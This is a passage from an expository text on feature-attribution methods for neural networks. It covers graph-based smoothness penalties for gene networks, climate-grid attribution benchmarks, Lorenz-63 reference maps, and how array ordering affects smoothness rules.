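Contextual decomposition scores a phrase directly. It splits every value inside the network into a part due to the phrase and a part due to everything else, then carries both parts forward to the output. Erion and colleagues point out that this is efficient for a few groups of features but needs special rules for each type of layer, which can make it difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks, including most current language models.

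Gradients have a problem in text similar to the one in DNA. Language models represent each word or word fragment as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a small step away from the list for "good" usually leads to a point that represents no word. The correction for DNA doesn't apply because these numbers don't have to add up to a fixed total. Replacing the word and running the model again tests the word's effect more directly.

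### Differences across the edges of a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. Two nodes that share an edge are neighbours. In a gene network, an edge means that two genes or their proteins probably interact. Interacting genes often have correlated activity, but the correlation can be negative if one gene suppresses the other.

Erion and colleagues used such a network to predict how well drugs kill the cancer cells of leukaemia patients. The data covered 218 patients and 145 drugs, and the test patients did not appear in the training data. The inputs were the activity of the patient's genes and the identity of the drug. During a final phase of training, they added the penalty

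Σ W_ij (φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)²

where W_ij is the strength of the edge between genes i and j, and φ̄ᵢ is the average absolute score of gene i over all the examples. For two genes with averages of 3 and 1 and an edge of strength 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × 2² = 2.

The penalty uses absolute values, so connected genes can have scores of opposite sign. If an edge joined the two pixels, the penalty would be zero for model C, the edge detector, because both pixels matter equally on average, and positive for model A, which ignores x₂. The penalty therefore encodes the assumption that connected genes are about equally important, which is weaker and more plausible than assuming they have the same effect.

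The network with the penalty predicted drug response significantly better than the same network without it, over ten training runs each. Erion and colleagues then placed the same number of edges at random. With this random graph, the predictions did not differ significantly from those made without a penalty, so the benefit evidently came from the biological information in the graph rather than from smoothing itself. However, a completely random graph is an extreme case, and the experiment doesn't show how many wrong edges would cancel the benefit. A graph for the wrong tissue, for instance, might have many correct edges and some harmful ones.

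The important genes in the penalised network also belonged to more known biological pathways. This is weaker evidence, because pathways consist largely of interacting genes, and the penalty gives interacting genes similar scores whether or not the drug response depends on all of them.

### Oceans that vary together

Adjacent cells in a climate grid usually have similar temperatures, but distant regions can vary together too. During El Niño, for example, the eastern tropical Pacific warms and weather changes in many other parts of the world. Climate scientists call such links teleconnections.

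The bound on association maps applies to distant cells as well, because it depends only on their correlation. There is also a version for cells that vary in opposite directions:

|corr(x₁, y) + corr(x₂, y)| ≤ √(2(1 + ρ))

If two regions have a correlation of −0.8 and the first has a correlation of 0.9 with the output, the second must have a correlation of −0.27 or lower with the output. A penalty on differences between adjacent cells cannot represent this relationship. A blur wide enough to span both regions would let their scores cancel.

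Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes built long-range correlations into a benchmark in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021). They generated a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 458 cells, using the correlations observed between cells around the world. The output for each map was a sum of piecewise linear functions, one per cell, as in the later experiment by Krell and colleagues. They also used the observed correlations to draw the functions' slopes, so cells that warm together tend to have similar slopes, even in different oceans. In one example, the positive contributions were mainly in the eastern tropical Pacific, the southern Pacific and the southeastern Indian Ocean, and there were negative contributions in the Atlantic.

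A network learned the function almost perfectly, explaining 99% of the variance. Maps from gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions. The average for the gradient and SmoothGrad was close to zero. The gradient measures sensitivity, so this low correlation does not mean it failed. For example, a cell with a slope of 2 that is half a unit colder than normal has a gradient of 2 but contributes −1. About half of all cells are colder than normal, and in those cells the gradient and the contribution have opposite signs.

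Mamalakis and colleagues constructed the true maps to be spatially coherent. The benchmark can show which methods recover such a pattern, but it isn't evidence that the real climate has one.

### Smooth maps with the wrong signs

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, tested convolutional networks on pictures containing circular and square frames. The network had to decide which shape covered more pixels and was right more than 99% of the time. In the correct map, the pixels of one shape count for the decision and those of the other count against it. The table gives approximate correlations with this map for the examples they examined.

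| Method | Correlation with the correct map |
|---|---|
| LRP that passes back only positive contributions | 0.1–0.2 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP with different rules for different layers | 0.8–0.9 |

The best and worst methods both produced smooth maps. The worst one gave both shapes the same sign, so its map looked clean but did not show the comparison the network was making.

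Mamalakis and colleagues then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, and most forms of LRP now gave the interior of the frames a score of zero, because those pixels were now zero. Converting temperatures from kelvin to Celsius could change an attribution map for climate data in the same way.

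In their last test, a network counted atmospheric rivers, which are long narrow bands of moist air, in weather simulated by a climate model. The gradient-based maps were too noisy to interpret. Other methods gave cleaner maps, but there was no correct map to compare them with, and the network was right only 62% of the time.

### The Lorenz-63 system

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a study from August, obtained correct answers from physics instead. They used the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection that is famous for its chaotic behaviour:

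dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

A network learned to forecast the three variables a short time ahead, with an R² of 0.9999. Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate the derivatives of the true future state with respect to the present one. They used these to make three reference maps: the derivatives themselves, the derivatives multiplied by the current values, and the derivatives accumulated along a path from a baseline.

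Each family of methods agreed best with its own reference. The sizes of the scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, except for the form of LRP that uses only positive contributions. When Higgs and colleagues compared the two families of contribution methods with each other's references, the correlations were 0.19 to 0.33. This supports the view that the methods measure different things.

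For most methods, the maps were furthest from the physical references in the stable parts of the system, where the forecasts tended to be best. Small errors hardly grow there, so a network can have the wrong derivatives and still forecast well. The references describe the physical system, not the network, so a map that disagrees with them may be correctly showing the network's unrealistic derivatives.

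Lorenz-63 has no grid, so it can't test a spatial smoothness rule. A study by Baño-Medina and colleagues, which Higgs and colleagues review, is more informative. With both a physical model and an AI weather model, the study traced the strengthening of the storm Xynthia to a narrow filament of moisture. Distant cells along the filament belong together, while a cell just outside it may hardly matter.

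### Reordering the array

One can check whether a smoothness rule depends on the layout of the array by storing the inputs in a different order, applying the rule, and putting the scores back in their original places. Reordering changes the result of a penalty on adjacent columns, but not the result of a rule that uses measured correlations or a penalty on the edges of a gene network, provided that the edges move with the genes.

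For photographs, recordings and DNA, the order of the array contains information, so a local rule can be reasonable. For a global grid, the rule should at least connect the two edges of the map and separate oceans on opposite sides of a strip of land. Correlations can add links between distant cells, but they need enough data, because 458 cells form more than 100,000 pairs and some will appear correlated by chance in a short record.

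A well-chosen neighbourhood shows which inputs to consider together, but those inputs may still need different scores, as with "not" and "good". Higgs and colleagues recommend scoring correlated inputs as a group, for example by giving one score to a weather front instead of one to each grid cell it crosses.
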